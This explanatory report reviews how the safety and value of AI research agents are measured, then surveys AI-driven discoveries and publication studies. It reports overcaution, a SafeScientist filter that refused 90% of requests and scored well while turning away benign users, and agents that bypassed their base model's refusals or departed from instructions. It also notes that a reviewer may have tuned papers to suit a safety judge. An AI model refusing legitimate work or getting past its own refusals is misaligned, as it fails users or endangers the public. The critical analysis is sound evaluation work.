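In *SafeScientist*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 240 risky research requests in six fields, including biology, chemistry and medicine. In a quarter of them, the user openly wants to do harm, and in another quarter the user hides a harmful purpose. In the rest, the user means no harm, but the research might have harmful consequences they haven't foreseen, or the work itself is dangerous, such as work with infectious patients. Another 120 tasks require the agent to operate simulated laboratory instruments, and the researchers specified which settings are unsafe.

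The team built a research agent, also called SafeScientist, to handle such requests. It has a filter that can refuse a request, monitors for the agents' discussions and tool use, and an ethics reviewer that revises the final paper. The team compared it with two existing agents on 20 of the biology requests, and GPT-4o rated the safety of the results on a scale up to 5.

| System | Requests refused | Safety score |
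|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 0% | 2.45 |
| Agent Laboratory | 15% | 2.45 |
| SafeScientist without the filter | 0% | 3.30 |
| SafeScientist with the filter | 90% | 4.83 |

The score of 4.83 is high mainly because every refusal automatically counted as a 5. The filter refused 18 of the 20 requests, so the other two must have averaged about 3.3, the same as without the filter. An agent that refused every request would have had a perfect score. About half of the requests in the benchmark come from users who mean no harm, so the filter almost certainly turned many of these users away.

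The rise from 2.45 to 3.30 is more informative because it involved no refusals. But Zhu and colleagues gave the judge instructions similar in design to those of the ethics reviewer, so the score may have risen partly because the reviewer had revised papers in ways that suited the judge.

The instrument tasks are harder to pass by refusing or by careful wording. Even when users meant well, only 43% of the agent's actions followed the safety rules. A monitor raised this to 50%. *SciTrace* (2026), a later system tested on the same tasks, adds a check on whole sequences of actions, because steps that each pass the monitor can be dangerous together.

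*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 19 models understood laboratory hazards. The best model answered 87% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly. But when models read a description of a realistic laboratory and had to list the dangers themselves, none scored above 70%. The small model GPT-4o-mini came first on this task partly because it wrote longer lists, and it fell behind the larger GPT-4o when both had to name the same number of hazards. All of these models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

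Knowing the right answer may also not be enough to carry out an experiment. *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* found that models that were good at answering questions about materials did poorly when they had to run a real microscope, and that they sometimes departed from their instructions.

### What refusal rates leave out

Giving a model tools can make it less likely to refuse. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, put 2,400 dangerous questions from 12 disciplines to 31 AI systems. They scored each answer as

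harm = H × R × (E + N)/8.

H is the severity of the danger in the question, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the system refuses and 1 if it answers. E measures how usable the answer is, and N measures how much it adds to what people can easily find, both from 1 to 4. The highest possible score is therefore 5.

| System | Questions refused | Average harm, all questions | Average harm, answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
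| o3 | 82% | 0.60 | 3.37 |
| o3 Deep Research | 45% | 1.60 | 2.93 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19% | 1.44 | 1.78 |

The research agent built on OpenAI's model o3 refused far fewer questions than o3 itself, and its responses were almost three times as harmful on average. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes a similar problem with web-browsing agents, which attempted harmful tasks that the underlying model refused in conversation. Developers therefore need to test the complete agent.

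Li and colleagues conclude that a high refusal rate doesn't make a model safe, because o3's answers were very harmful when it didn't refuse. GPT-5.4 seldom refused but usually left out the dangerous details. The distinction is useful, but o3's responses were still less harmful on average across all the questions. Its refusals are weak protection only if something removes them, as the research agent partly did.

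Refusal rates can also mislead in the other direction. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) notes that fewer explicit refusals don't imply correspondingly more harmful answers, since a model can fail to help without explicitly refusing. *RefusalBench* (2026) argues that refusal rates rank models incorrectly on requests about biological research.

### Noticing harm without being asked

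Refusing a harmful request is different from noticing that a promising line of work is harmful. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to find a better weedkiller, which is a reasonable request. After three months, the agent has an excellent candidate, but soil measurements suggest that it will wash into the river. The agent has to recognize that this could harm people downstream, whom nobody mentioned, and report the problem even though its task is to improve the harvest.

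*Risks of AI scientists* warns that AI systems may lack this kind of foresight. For example, an agent might follow every step of a chemical procedure correctly and still produce a toxic gas that an experienced chemist would have expected.

None of the safety tests described above directly measures this kind of noticing. LabSafety Bench asks models to list hazards, which reveals that there are hazards to find. SciHazard includes the danger in the question. SafeScientist comes closer because it includes requests from well-meaning users, but the risk is still present at the start, and a filter that refuses nearly everything is scored as having detected it.

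*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also comes close to such a test. It examines how models respond to requests for experiments that raise concerns about the welfare of AI systems, and measures how often they refuse, or remove the harmful part and explain the change. For an experiment involving distress, Claude Opus did one or the other 17% of the time, and GPT, Gemini and Grok models did so 1% of the time. When the user said that the experiment wasn't for research, Claude's rate rose to 51%. The models had to recognise the concern themselves, but it was again part of the request rather than emerging from the work.

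In a direct test, researchers could give agents long, legitimate projects and place evidence of harm in the data for some of them. They would count how often agents raised the problem without being prompted, and how often agents raised false alarms in otherwise identical projects with harmless data.

False alarms would matter a great deal, because people might soon stop reading the warnings. Suppose 10 projects in 1,000 have a hidden harm, and an agent reports 90% of the harmful projects but also 5% of the harmless ones. It would give 9 correct warnings and about 50 false ones, even though it would judge more than 90% of the projects correctly.

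What a system detects also depends on its goal. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and three colleagues gave an early demonstration that whether a molecule generator's output helps or harms depends on what the generator is rewarded for. Testing how well such a generator achieves its goal can't show whether the goal is good.

### Why good scores may not mean social benefit

The weed-control technique described earlier would do well in almost all of these tests, even though its run-off would leave the village worse off. Experts would probably rate it as novel, feasible and effective, since it works. It would score well on a benchmark based on harvests. There would be no reason for a safety filter to block it, because controlling weeds is a normal goal for a farmer.

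Peer ratings are a proxy for benefit because reviewers judge whether an idea is interesting and likely to work, mostly from the point of view of people who might use it. Other people the idea could affect don't review research proposals. Reviewers could consider them if the review form included a question about effects on others, but even experts would often have to guess, as they did about effectiveness in 2024.

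A benchmark score is a measurement rather than a guess, but it covers only what the benchmark's designers chose to measure. The training methods that Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested did better on measures of bad behaviour, but Anthropic cautions that such evaluations are only proxies for models' real-world behaviour. Its researchers also didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

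Tests outside the laboratory help, but they have the same limitation. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) reports that senior academics found 88% of 25 machine-generated hypotheses at least moderately novel. The team then ran an A/B test, which compares the responses of people who see different versions of something, and found an effect of 344%. This is strong evidence that the hypothesis predicted how people would respond, but it doesn't show whether the response was good for them.

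Refusal rates are a proxy for the harm that a system prevents, but they do not measure the good it does. Refusing to help with work on a dangerous virus may prevent an attack or delay a vaccine, and the refusal is counted the same way in either case. To learn which happened, researchers would have to find out what the person who made the request did next.

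## Case reports of discoveries made by AI systems

A few AI-generated discoveries are old enough for outsiders to trace them from the original question into use. Five of them, from biology, medicine, machine learning, mathematics and cryptography, can be compared by who chose the problem, what the AI contributed, who checked the result, who has adopted it, and whether anyone has benefited or been harmed.

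### Co-Scientist and an answer partly in print

Co-Scientist, Google's set of hypothesis-generating agents, became famous for explaining how certain stretches of DNA reach many species of bacteria, although a few biologists already knew the answer. These stretches, studied by José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London, build their own protein shells but not the tails that inject DNA into a new cell, so they take tails from viruses that infect bacteria. Such viruses usually infect only a few species, yet the same stretches of DNA turn up in many. Penadés and Costa's team had found by experiment that a shell can pick up tails from several kinds of virus, and that different tails give access to different species.

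Before publishing their explanation, the biologists gave Co-Scientist the puzzle without the answer. *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (Horizons, 2025) describes the puzzle as an old research question that Google took up to test the system. Within two days, Co-Scientist produced a ranked list of hypotheses with the team's explanation at the top. *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* (Dolan, 2025) contrasts this with the decade the biologists had needed.

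The decade isn't a fair comparison because the biologists spent much of it on experiments to show that the explanation was true, whereas Co-Scientist only had to suggest it. They had also turned years of observations into a clear question. Co-Scientist's materials included a paper they had published in 2023, which showed that these stretches of DNA take tails from viruses. Penadés told New Scientist that all the pieces had already been published and that the system had put them together.

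Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)*, a guide for researchers, credits the system with independently arriving at an unpublished mechanism. That is true of the last step, from the idea of taking tails to the idea of taking them from viruses of several species. Knowing the answer makes it hard to judge how big that step was. A fairer test would give the same background to 20 microbiologists who hadn't heard the result and count how many ranked the same explanation first.

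The same dispute arose over liver scarring. Thakur describes a study that tested 25 drugs on small lab-grown models of human liver tissue. Co-Scientist had recommended three drugs that affect how cells regulate their genes, and two of them significantly reduced scarring. Gary Peltz of Stanford University, who led the work, had picked two other drug targets himself, but drugs aimed at those did not help. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told New Scientist, however, that the recommended drugs' effects on scarring were already well established. If he is right, Co-Scientist identified old findings worth revisiting, which is useful but is not a new discovery.

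The people who checked these hypotheses weren't fully independent either. Penadés, Costa and Peltz all co-authored *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Costa and colleagues, 2026), the main paper on the system. Nature received the paper in March 2025 and accepted it almost 14 months later, so even reviewing it took far longer than generating the hypotheses.

So far, only researchers have adopted Co-Scientist's results. Writing for Google, Meares (2026) describes some of their projects in *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems*. No patient is known to have benefited. The treatments suggested by Robin, a similar system, would also still need preclinical tests and clinical trials (Nature Asia, 2026).

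However, the law doesn't always require a trial for a new use of an old drug. One of the two successful liver drugs, vorinostat, is already on sale for a type of lymphoma, and American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for another disease if they think it will help. The law would allow them to give vorinostat to liver patients, but few would do so based on a laboratory test, because doctors are cautious and insurers refuse to pay.

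### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is further along in development than any of Co-Scientist's suggestions. It is an experimental treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, presents it as the first drug of its kind for which AI found both the biological target and the molecule.

The company chose the disease, and its software ranked possible targets using gene activity data and the scientific literature. From these, its scientists chose TNIK, a protein that other researchers had studied mainly in colorectal cancer. Another program then designed molecules to block TNIK. Chemists made and tested fewer than 80 of them, and the company had a drug candidate after about 18 months.

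Xu, Ren and colleagues published the first controlled trial in patients in Nature Medicine in June 2025. They randomly assigned 71 people at 22 sites in China to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, mainly to test safety. In the treatment groups, 72% to 83% of patients had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on the placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

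The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a deep breath.

| Group | Patients | Average change in 12 weeks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | −20 ml | −116 to +76 ml |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | +98 ml | +11 to +186 ml |

The difference is about 119 ml, which would be a very good result in a disease where lung capacity normally declines. But a rough calculation from these intervals gives it a 95% range of just below zero to around 245 ml. In November 2024, before publication, the company had reported a decline of 62 ml in the placebo group, which made the drug's advantage look about 40 ml larger than in the published results.

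The trial was too small to be conclusive. If the true difference is 119 ml and patients vary as much as they did here, a trial needs about 36 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a smaller effect would take many more. Nerandomilast, another drug for the same disease, reduced the loss of lung capacity by 69 ml compared with a placebo, according to AJMC's *Nerandomilast Slows Lung Function Decline in Patients With IPF* (2025). That result came from a phase 3 trial with 1,177 patients, the large kind of trial that regulators normally expect before approval.

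Doctors also use large trials to find uncommon harms. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1% of those who take it. Among 54 people, the number who took rentosertib, the chance of even one case would be only 42%. Among 785 people, roughly the number in the nerandomilast trial, at least one case would be almost certain.

Rentosertib remains experimental and still has to pass a trial of that size. AI shortened the early part of the drug's development, but testing has taken far longer than that early work. The company had its candidate molecule around the start of 2021 and published the results from 71 patients more than four years later. Even if AI systems produce ten times as many candidates, each will still need years of testing, and hospitals have a limited number of patients who can join a trial.

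### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI and its academic partners, generates an idea in machine learning, searches the literature, writes and runs the code, draws the figures and writes the paper. It works entirely on computers, so it can complete a study without waiting for a laboratory or a patient. Nature published an account of the system in 2026.

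Its best-known test took place in 2025 at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. People supplied the broad topic and selected three of the system's papers to submit, but didn't edit them. The workshop's organisers had agreed to the experiment. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones. One of the three papers scored high enough for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it as promised.

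The accepted paper proposed a way of training neural networks to combine familiar elements into new ones, and reported that the method didn't help. This suited the workshop, which was devoted to disappointing results. The paper is also a small counterexample to the finding by Bao and colleagues that AI systems hardly ever propose the absence of an effect, although here too the system first predicted that the method would work and reported the failure only after running the experiment.

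Acceptance was a fairly weak check because workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference does. Sakana's researchers judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference, and they also found mistaken citations. In a separate evaluation of an earlier version, Joeran Beel and colleagues reported that 5 of 12 experiments failed because of coding errors, and that the system described well-known techniques as new. Ying (2026), in *The AI scientist arrives*, regards the system as part of a historic shift but says the persistent limitations of such tools include invented facts, silent errors and results that others can't reproduce.

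Silent errors are the most troubling of these. Someone will notice if a program crashes, but if it runs to the end and accidentally tests a method on the data used to train it, the paper will look normal while overstating how well the method works. A reviewer who reads only the paper is unlikely to find the mistake.

Nobody has adopted the withdrawn paper's result, and it did no known harm, but the time reviewers spend on such papers could become a form of external harm. Beel and colleagues put the cost of generating a paper at $6 to $15. If three reviewers each spend three hours on it, the submission takes up nine hours of unpaid work. The ICLR test involved only three papers, and the organisers had consented.

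### Two proofs that software can check

Mathematics comes closest to solving the problem of silent errors. In November 2026, AI systems proved two long-standing conjectures in theoretical computer science, and the proof checker Lean verified the arguments.

One of them, VP ≠ VNP, concerns how hard it is to compute certain formulas. For a square of four numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger squares, both are sums of the same products, except that some have minus signs in the determinant. With 20 rows and columns, each sum has about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> products.

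The determinant has a shortcut that takes only several thousand steps. In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. VP is, roughly, the class of formulas that people can compute with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. VNP contains formulas of the form

f(x) = Σ<sub>e</sub> g(x, e),

where g is in VP and e runs through every possible string of zeros and ones of a certain length. The permanent is one of the hardest formulas in VNP, so showing that it isn't in VP separates the two classes.

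Eisele (2026) notes in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Anthropic credited its proof to a research version of Claude. OpenAI released a proof soon after Anthropic did. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that both proofs came with versions for Lean.

The other result is a conjecture that Aaronson himself posed with Andris Ambainis. It concerns formulas of degree d whose inputs are all +1 or −1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. An input's influence measures how much the value changes, on average, when that input flips. The conjecture holds that at least one input must have an influence of at least

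(variance / d)<sup>c</sup>,

where c is a constant and the variance measures how much the formula's value varies overall.

This limits what quantum computers can do. If a quantum computer reads its data T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can repeatedly look up the most influential remaining piece of data and fix its value. There is always an influential piece left until the answer barely varies, so this doesn't take exponentially more steps than the quantum computer needed. The argument works for most random inputs but not for data with a special structure, so it doesn't rule out quantum computers breaking encryption.

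According to The Quantum Insider, a research system at the start-up Physical Superintelligence found the proof on the third day of a run, using an Anthropic model that isn't public. Aaronson wrote that Lean had certified this proof too, and that human experts had gone through and understood it.

A proof written in Lean, a formal language, spells out every step, and a small core program checks that each step follows from the rules. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and however persuasive it sounds. A sign error like the one that led OpenAI to withdraw manuscripts in October would make the proof fail this check.

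People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it does. Lean's library, for example, defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a theorem about a fraction can cover cases that its reader did not intend. If someone defined VP slightly wrongly, Lean could certify a valid proof of a different theorem. Readers must also confirm that nobody added an unproved assumption. But checking a page or two of definitions is far easier than checking a long proof, and many people can do it independently.

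The proof checker does not measure a theorem's value. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, called VP ≠ VNP "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". It will change hardly any software, because programmers already assumed that the permanent of a matrix could not be computed quickly. Its value probably lies in its methods, if mathematicians can apply them to open problems such as P versus NP. That will take time and people who understand the proofs.

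People had posed both problems many years earlier, so AI didn't choose the overall research direction. Neither theorem has done any known harm, apart from adding to young mathematicians' worries about their careers. If all AI-generated discoveries were like these two, there would be little reason to fear that they would steer society in harmful directions.

### Weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA

Discoveries in cryptography use similar mathematics, but they can be dangerous. RSA is widely used to encrypt data and to sign files, so that a computer can check whether a software update comes from its maker. On November 6, 2026, Google DeepMind announced that AI agents had found two ways to make attacks on old 1024-bit RSA keys cheaper. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

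People chose the target, a retired system. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) explains that researchers like to study such systems because they can safely test the strength of encryption on them. Two DeepMind researchers led the work with Nadia Heninger and Emmanuel Thomé, experienced cryptographers from outside the company. The team attacked only a test key in a closed simulation and published two technical papers.

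AI agents did a substantial part of the work in forging an RSA signature. In *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, a report on a Russian security site, Antipov (2026) says that two agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 experiments and fixed their own errors. The forgery took 3.2 days and the equivalent of 391 years of work by one processor core. When another group carried out the same attack on the same key in September, it took five months and 1,380 core-years.

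In elapsed time, the agents were about 48 times as fast as the earlier group. But they needed only 3.5 times less computing, so most of the difference came from running about 14 times as many processors at once. The tests also differed somewhat, because the earlier group attacked a real security device and DeepMind's team attacked a software imitation. Antipov attributes the saving mainly to better code and organisation rather than a new way of breaking RSA.

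Some larger improvements are still theoretical. DeepMind's team estimates that when an attacker breaks many keys at once, one new method would require about 30 times less computation for each additional key, but nobody has implemented it. Other cryptographers can now check these calculations.

The known consequences are modest. American standards have long ruled out creating new signatures with 1024-bit keys, though they still allow computers to verify old ones. Organisations that never replaced such keys now have another reason to do so. Some may not know that an old machine still relies on one, and their customers won't know either. The reassurance about longer keys also has limits, because the September technique lowers the estimated security of 2048-bit and 4096-bit keys in some uses, according to TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026).

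### When the target is still in use

DeepMind could publish its results within weeks because standards bodies had already retired the target. Publication is harder if people still depend on the system. Researchers then usually tell those who can repair the flaw privately before telling everyone else, a practice called coordinated disclosure.

HAWK was a proposed method for digital signatures that even quantum computers couldn't forge, and the US standards agency NIST was evaluating it. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview, working largely alone, found a weakness in it in about 60 hours. For the smallest test version, this cut the work needed to recover a secret key from about 2<sup>64</sup> operations to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of 67 million. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave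 advance copies to government and industry before publishing in late July. The designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew HAWK from the evaluation.

The discovery probably did good here, because hardly anyone would have learned of the flaw in time if a criminal had found it after HAWK became a standard. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026; quoted in Willison, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green is optimistic more broadly. He argues that NIST is considering many different candidates because some may fail, so this is a very good time for a powerful new way of testing them. This optimism depends on some candidates surviving. If AI undermined all the mathematical problems that encryption relies on, finding out early would be of limited help.

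More recent findings have posed much harder problems for disclosure. Anthropic found results that weaken long-term confidence in lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the new encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the company showed the results to the US government and a panel of outside cryptographers before publishing them. On December 2, American security agencies announced that AI companies had also disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in current use. The agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption.

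*AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces these warnings to unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the lattice work. The security newsletter *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that both companies have since confirmed that they found weaknesses independently of each other. The companies are withholding their methods and haven't named the affected algorithms. They plan to move their own systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

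Keeping a discovery secret can lead to speculation, even though it gives defenders time. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how speculation in late November grew until Germany's information security agency was examining a claim that someone had broken 2048-bit RSA. A few days later, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they advised businesses to upgrade quickly.

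Keeping these weaknesses secret may also gain little time. Two companies found them within months of each other, so others may find them too. If five more groups each had a 10% chance of finding them every three months, there would be an 88% chance that at least one did within a year. Some of those groups might not tell anyone. Replacing the encryption in large systems often takes years, and the US government has given its agencies until 2035 to finish.

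### Trials and disclosure compared

Clinical trials and coordinated disclosure are both safeguards between a discovery and its use. A new drug stays off the market by default, because a company can't legally sell it until a regulator has seen evidence that it works and is reasonably safe. A dangerous finding about encryption, however, is usable as soon as someone has it, so disclosure works only if the finder chooses to cooperate, keeps the secret and tells the right people.

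In principle, an AI-generated drug faces the same trials as any other, so it is largely irrelevant that nobody fully understands how the software chose the molecule. This is one of the best answers to the worry that AI will remove the built-in check on innovation. For medicines, the check depends on a law that was passed after earlier drugs had done terrible damage and that applies whoever makes the discovery. It never depended on small steps or on the inventor's understanding.

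Drug trials, however, measure only what happens to the patients who take the drug. A trial of a new antibiotic can show that it cures infections, but not whether heavy use will breed resistant bacteria that infect other people ten years later. Most other discoveries don't go through trials, so a farmer or a software company can often adopt a new method the day after hearing about it.

### What case reports can't show

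The five cases show that AI systems can contribute to real discoveries, for which one good example is enough. They provide very little evidence of how often AI succeeds, because laboratories and companies rarely publish failed attempts.

Suppose 200 laboratories each test three drugs that an AI system recommended, and none of the drugs works. If 5% of useless drugs pass the laboratory test by chance, about 29 laboratories will have at least one success to report, and one or two of those will have at least two. Anyone who reads only those reports will conclude that the system is very good at finding drugs. The liver result is unlikely to be pure luck, since earlier research pointed in the same direction, but that research also makes it less of a discovery.

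Clinical Laboratory International (2026) reports that the Nature papers on Co-Scientist and Robin both call for better access to negative and unpublished results. AI systems learn from a literature that leaves out many failures, and people then judge those systems by published reports of their discoveries, which also leave out many failures. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and funders. While testing remains scarce, people will test the ideas that look best, which makes the published success rate even less typical of AI-generated ideas as a whole.

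Publication bias matters least for the proofs. An incorrect proof is very unlikely to pass Lean's checks by chance, and many strong mathematicians had tried to prove VP ≠ VNP for over 40 years. But nobody outside the companies knows how many other famous problems the same models tried and failed to solve.

None of the cases has a matched human project either. Measuring what AI added would require a team with the same question, money, computers and background information, but no AI. The RSA work comes closest because both groups attacked the same key, but DeepMind's team had far more processors and could learn from the earlier attempt. Peltz's own two choices in the liver study are a useful comparison, but one scientist's choices can't represent what human experts would do. Rentosertib is usually compared with the average drug project, which may have been harder from the start.

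The cases are also too recent to reveal slow harms. People used CFCs for more than 40 years before anyone saw the danger, and the oldest of these five discoveries is only about six years old. The lack of known long-term harm is therefore much weaker evidence of safety for the drug, which could have effects that take years to appear, than for the theorems. The table below compares the five cases.

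| Case | Who chose the problem | What AI contributed | Who checked | Uptake | Known benefit or harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | Biologists and Google | Hypotheses, partly from published findings | Biologists who collaborated with Google | Researchers only | Useful leads; no harm known |
| Rentosertib | Insilico Medicine | Ranked targets and designed molecules | Doctors in a trial with 71 patients | Trial patients only | Possible gain in lung capacity; some liver problems and diarrhoea |
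| The AI Scientist | People set the topic; AI chose the idea | The whole study and paper | Workshop reviewers and Sakana's researchers | None; the team withdrew the paper | Little benefit; some reviewers' time |
| Two proofs | Computer scientists, many years earlier | The proofs | Lean and human experts | Mathematicians and computer scientists | New knowledge; none known |
| 1024-bit RSA | DeepMind and outside cryptographers | Methods, code and experiments | The team; other experts can now check | A further reason to replace old keys | Earlier warning; no known attacks |

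## Publication data and surveys of scientists

Publication records give a broader picture of how AI is affecting science than five success stories can, because they cover millions of papers, including those that never made the news. They leave out unpublished work, and they show what scientists study but not whether it does any good.

Good evidence of this kind is scarce. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, posted a widely cited study reporting large gains in discovery among materials scientists who used AI. Six months later the university announced that it had "no confidence in the veracity of the research contained in the paper", according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025). Later in 2025, in a study of AlphaFold, Innovation Growth Lab (2025) still described robust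 evidence of AI's effects across science as limited.

### Why AI-assisted papers cover less ground

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, January 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to early 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

The researchers trained a language model to recognise, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI. They took the first training examples from eight AI journals and conferences, then added other publications that the model rated as mostly about AI. Twelve experts labelled samples by hand, and the model agreed with them well, with an F1 score of 0.875 out of 1. This score combines the share of flagged papers that use AI with the share of AI papers that the model finds. The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. It misses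 any use of AI that the authors didn't mention.

Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and led their first research project 1.37 years earlier. Some of this difference may come from how the study classifies people, because its analysis of careers counts anyone with at least one AI-assisted paper as an AI user. If 0.75% of papers used AI at random, a scientist with three papers would have a 2% chance of counting as a user, and one with 30 papers would have a 20% chance. Users would then look more productive even if AI didn't help them. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, so the classification is probably not the whole explanation, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish the cause.

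To measure the breadth of topics, the researchers used a second language model that turns each title and abstract into 768 numbers. These numbers work like coordinates on a map, with similar papers close together. From each field they drew 1,000 AI-assisted papers and 1,000 others. They found the average position of each group, c, and then the distance from c to the furthest paper:

c = (p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> + … + p<sub>n</sub>) / n

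breadth = the largest value of ‖p<sub>i</sub> − c‖

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the position of paper i. Suppose three papers lie on a line at 0, 3 and 9. Their average is 4 and the furthest paper is 5 away from it, so the breadth is 5. If the last paper were at 6 instead, the average would be 3 and the breadth would also be 3.

After 1,000 such draws, the median breadth was 4.63% smaller for the AI-assisted papers. The difference appeared in all six fields and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. A single unusual paper can change the breadth a lot, but a separate measure also showed that AI-assisted papers cluster more tightly around particular problems.

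The study compares AI-assisted papers with other papers, so the difference of almost 5% doesn't show that AI has narrowed science as a whole, though the paper's summary is worded almost as if it did. Adding a narrow group of papers to a broad one doesn't make the broad one narrower. Science as a whole narrows only if people write AI-assisted papers instead of papers on neglected subjects. That is plausible, since AI users receive more citations and earlier promotion, but this measure can't detect it. Papers that share a method also tend to resemble one another. A thousand papers that use electron microscopes would probably cover a narrower range of subjects than a thousand that don't, and few people would conclude that microscopes had harmed science.

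The study's explanation for the pattern is more worrying than the 4.63% itself. The use of AI in a subject depended on how much data the subject had, and had almost nothing to do with its funding or original impact. Hao and colleagues fear that scientists will neglect questions about the origins of natural phenomena, where data are by nature sparse. The imaginary hospital system also neglected damp housing because there was little data on it.

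The study also reports a 22% drop in scientists' engagement with one another. This refers to citations. If n papers cite the same original paper, and k is the number of times they cite each other, then

engagement = 2k / [n(n − 1)].

Ten papers form 45 possible pairs, so nine citations among them give an engagement of 20%. If engagement were 22% lower, there would be about seven citations. Hao and colleagues call such groups "lonely crowds" and think their members duplicate each other's work. The members might also be slower to notice that a popular method keeps failing, which would weaken the built-in check. However, the papers that cited an AI-assisted paper covered slightly more ground than those that cited other work. If a tool is useful in many areas, its users may have little reason to cite each other. For example, someone who uses AlphaFold to study a malaria protein doesn't need to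 cite someone who uses it to study a plant enzyme.

Most of these papers also predate AI systems that can propose discoveries. The most common methods include support vector machines and principal component analysis, which sort or summarise data that people have collected. The records end in March 2025, a month after Google announced Co-Scientist. Results for papers published since 2023 are similar, but Hao and colleagues regard them as preliminary. The study is therefore much better evidence about AI as a research tool than about AI-generated discoveries.

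### Why AlphaFold had the opposite effect

*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) studies a single tool, AlphaFold. In July 2021, researchers suddenly gained access to its predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins. In a database of about 570,000 well-documented proteins, 8% already had a structure from experiments, so AlphaFold's predictions added little for them. For most of the others, the predictions were new information. The paper compares how research on the two groups changed between 2017 and 2024.

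Suppose papers on the proteins with known structures rise from 1,000 to 1,100 a year, while papers on the others rise from 100 to 132. The known group shows roughly what would have happened without AlphaFold. The relative increase for the others is

1.32 / 1.10 − 1 = 20%.

Hill and Stein estimated relative increases of 16% to 25% over the whole period after the release, depending on how they counted papers, and of 35% to 40% by 2024. Before the release, research on both groups had grown at similar rates. Papers on the newly predicted proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite the main AlphaFold papers, which suggests that AlphaFold was responsible. A large imbalance remains, because proteins with known structures started with at least nine times as many papers each, and a 25% relative increase reduces a ninefold gap only to about sevenfold.

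In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin used the same release as a natural experiment and also reported that AI can broaden a field.

| | Hao and colleagues | Hill and Stein |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Many methods, mostly for analysing existing data | One set of predicted protein structures |
| Field | Six natural sciences | Protein research |
| Comparison | AI-assisted papers and other papers | Proteins that gained a structure and proteins that already had one |
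| Period | 1980 to early 2025 | 2017 to 2024 |
| Result | AI-assisted papers cover 4.63% less ground | Research on less-studied proteins rises by 15% to 40% relative to the rest |

Both results can be true. Hill and Stein counted every paper about a protein, including those by scientists who looked up a prediction but used no AI themselves. Hao and colleagues' map of papers might barely show a shift to neglected proteins, since a paper on an obscure protein can have an abstract very similar to that of a paper on a famous one.

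In both studies, researchers went where there was information. The most important difference is probably that most AI methods need existing data, so they attract people to well-documented subjects, while AlphaFold supplied information about poorly documented proteins. It could do so only because biologists had spent five decades working out about 130,000 structures by experiment, and few fields have comparable data. AI may therefore broaden research where its predictions are reliable beyond the data people have collected, and narrow it elsewhere.

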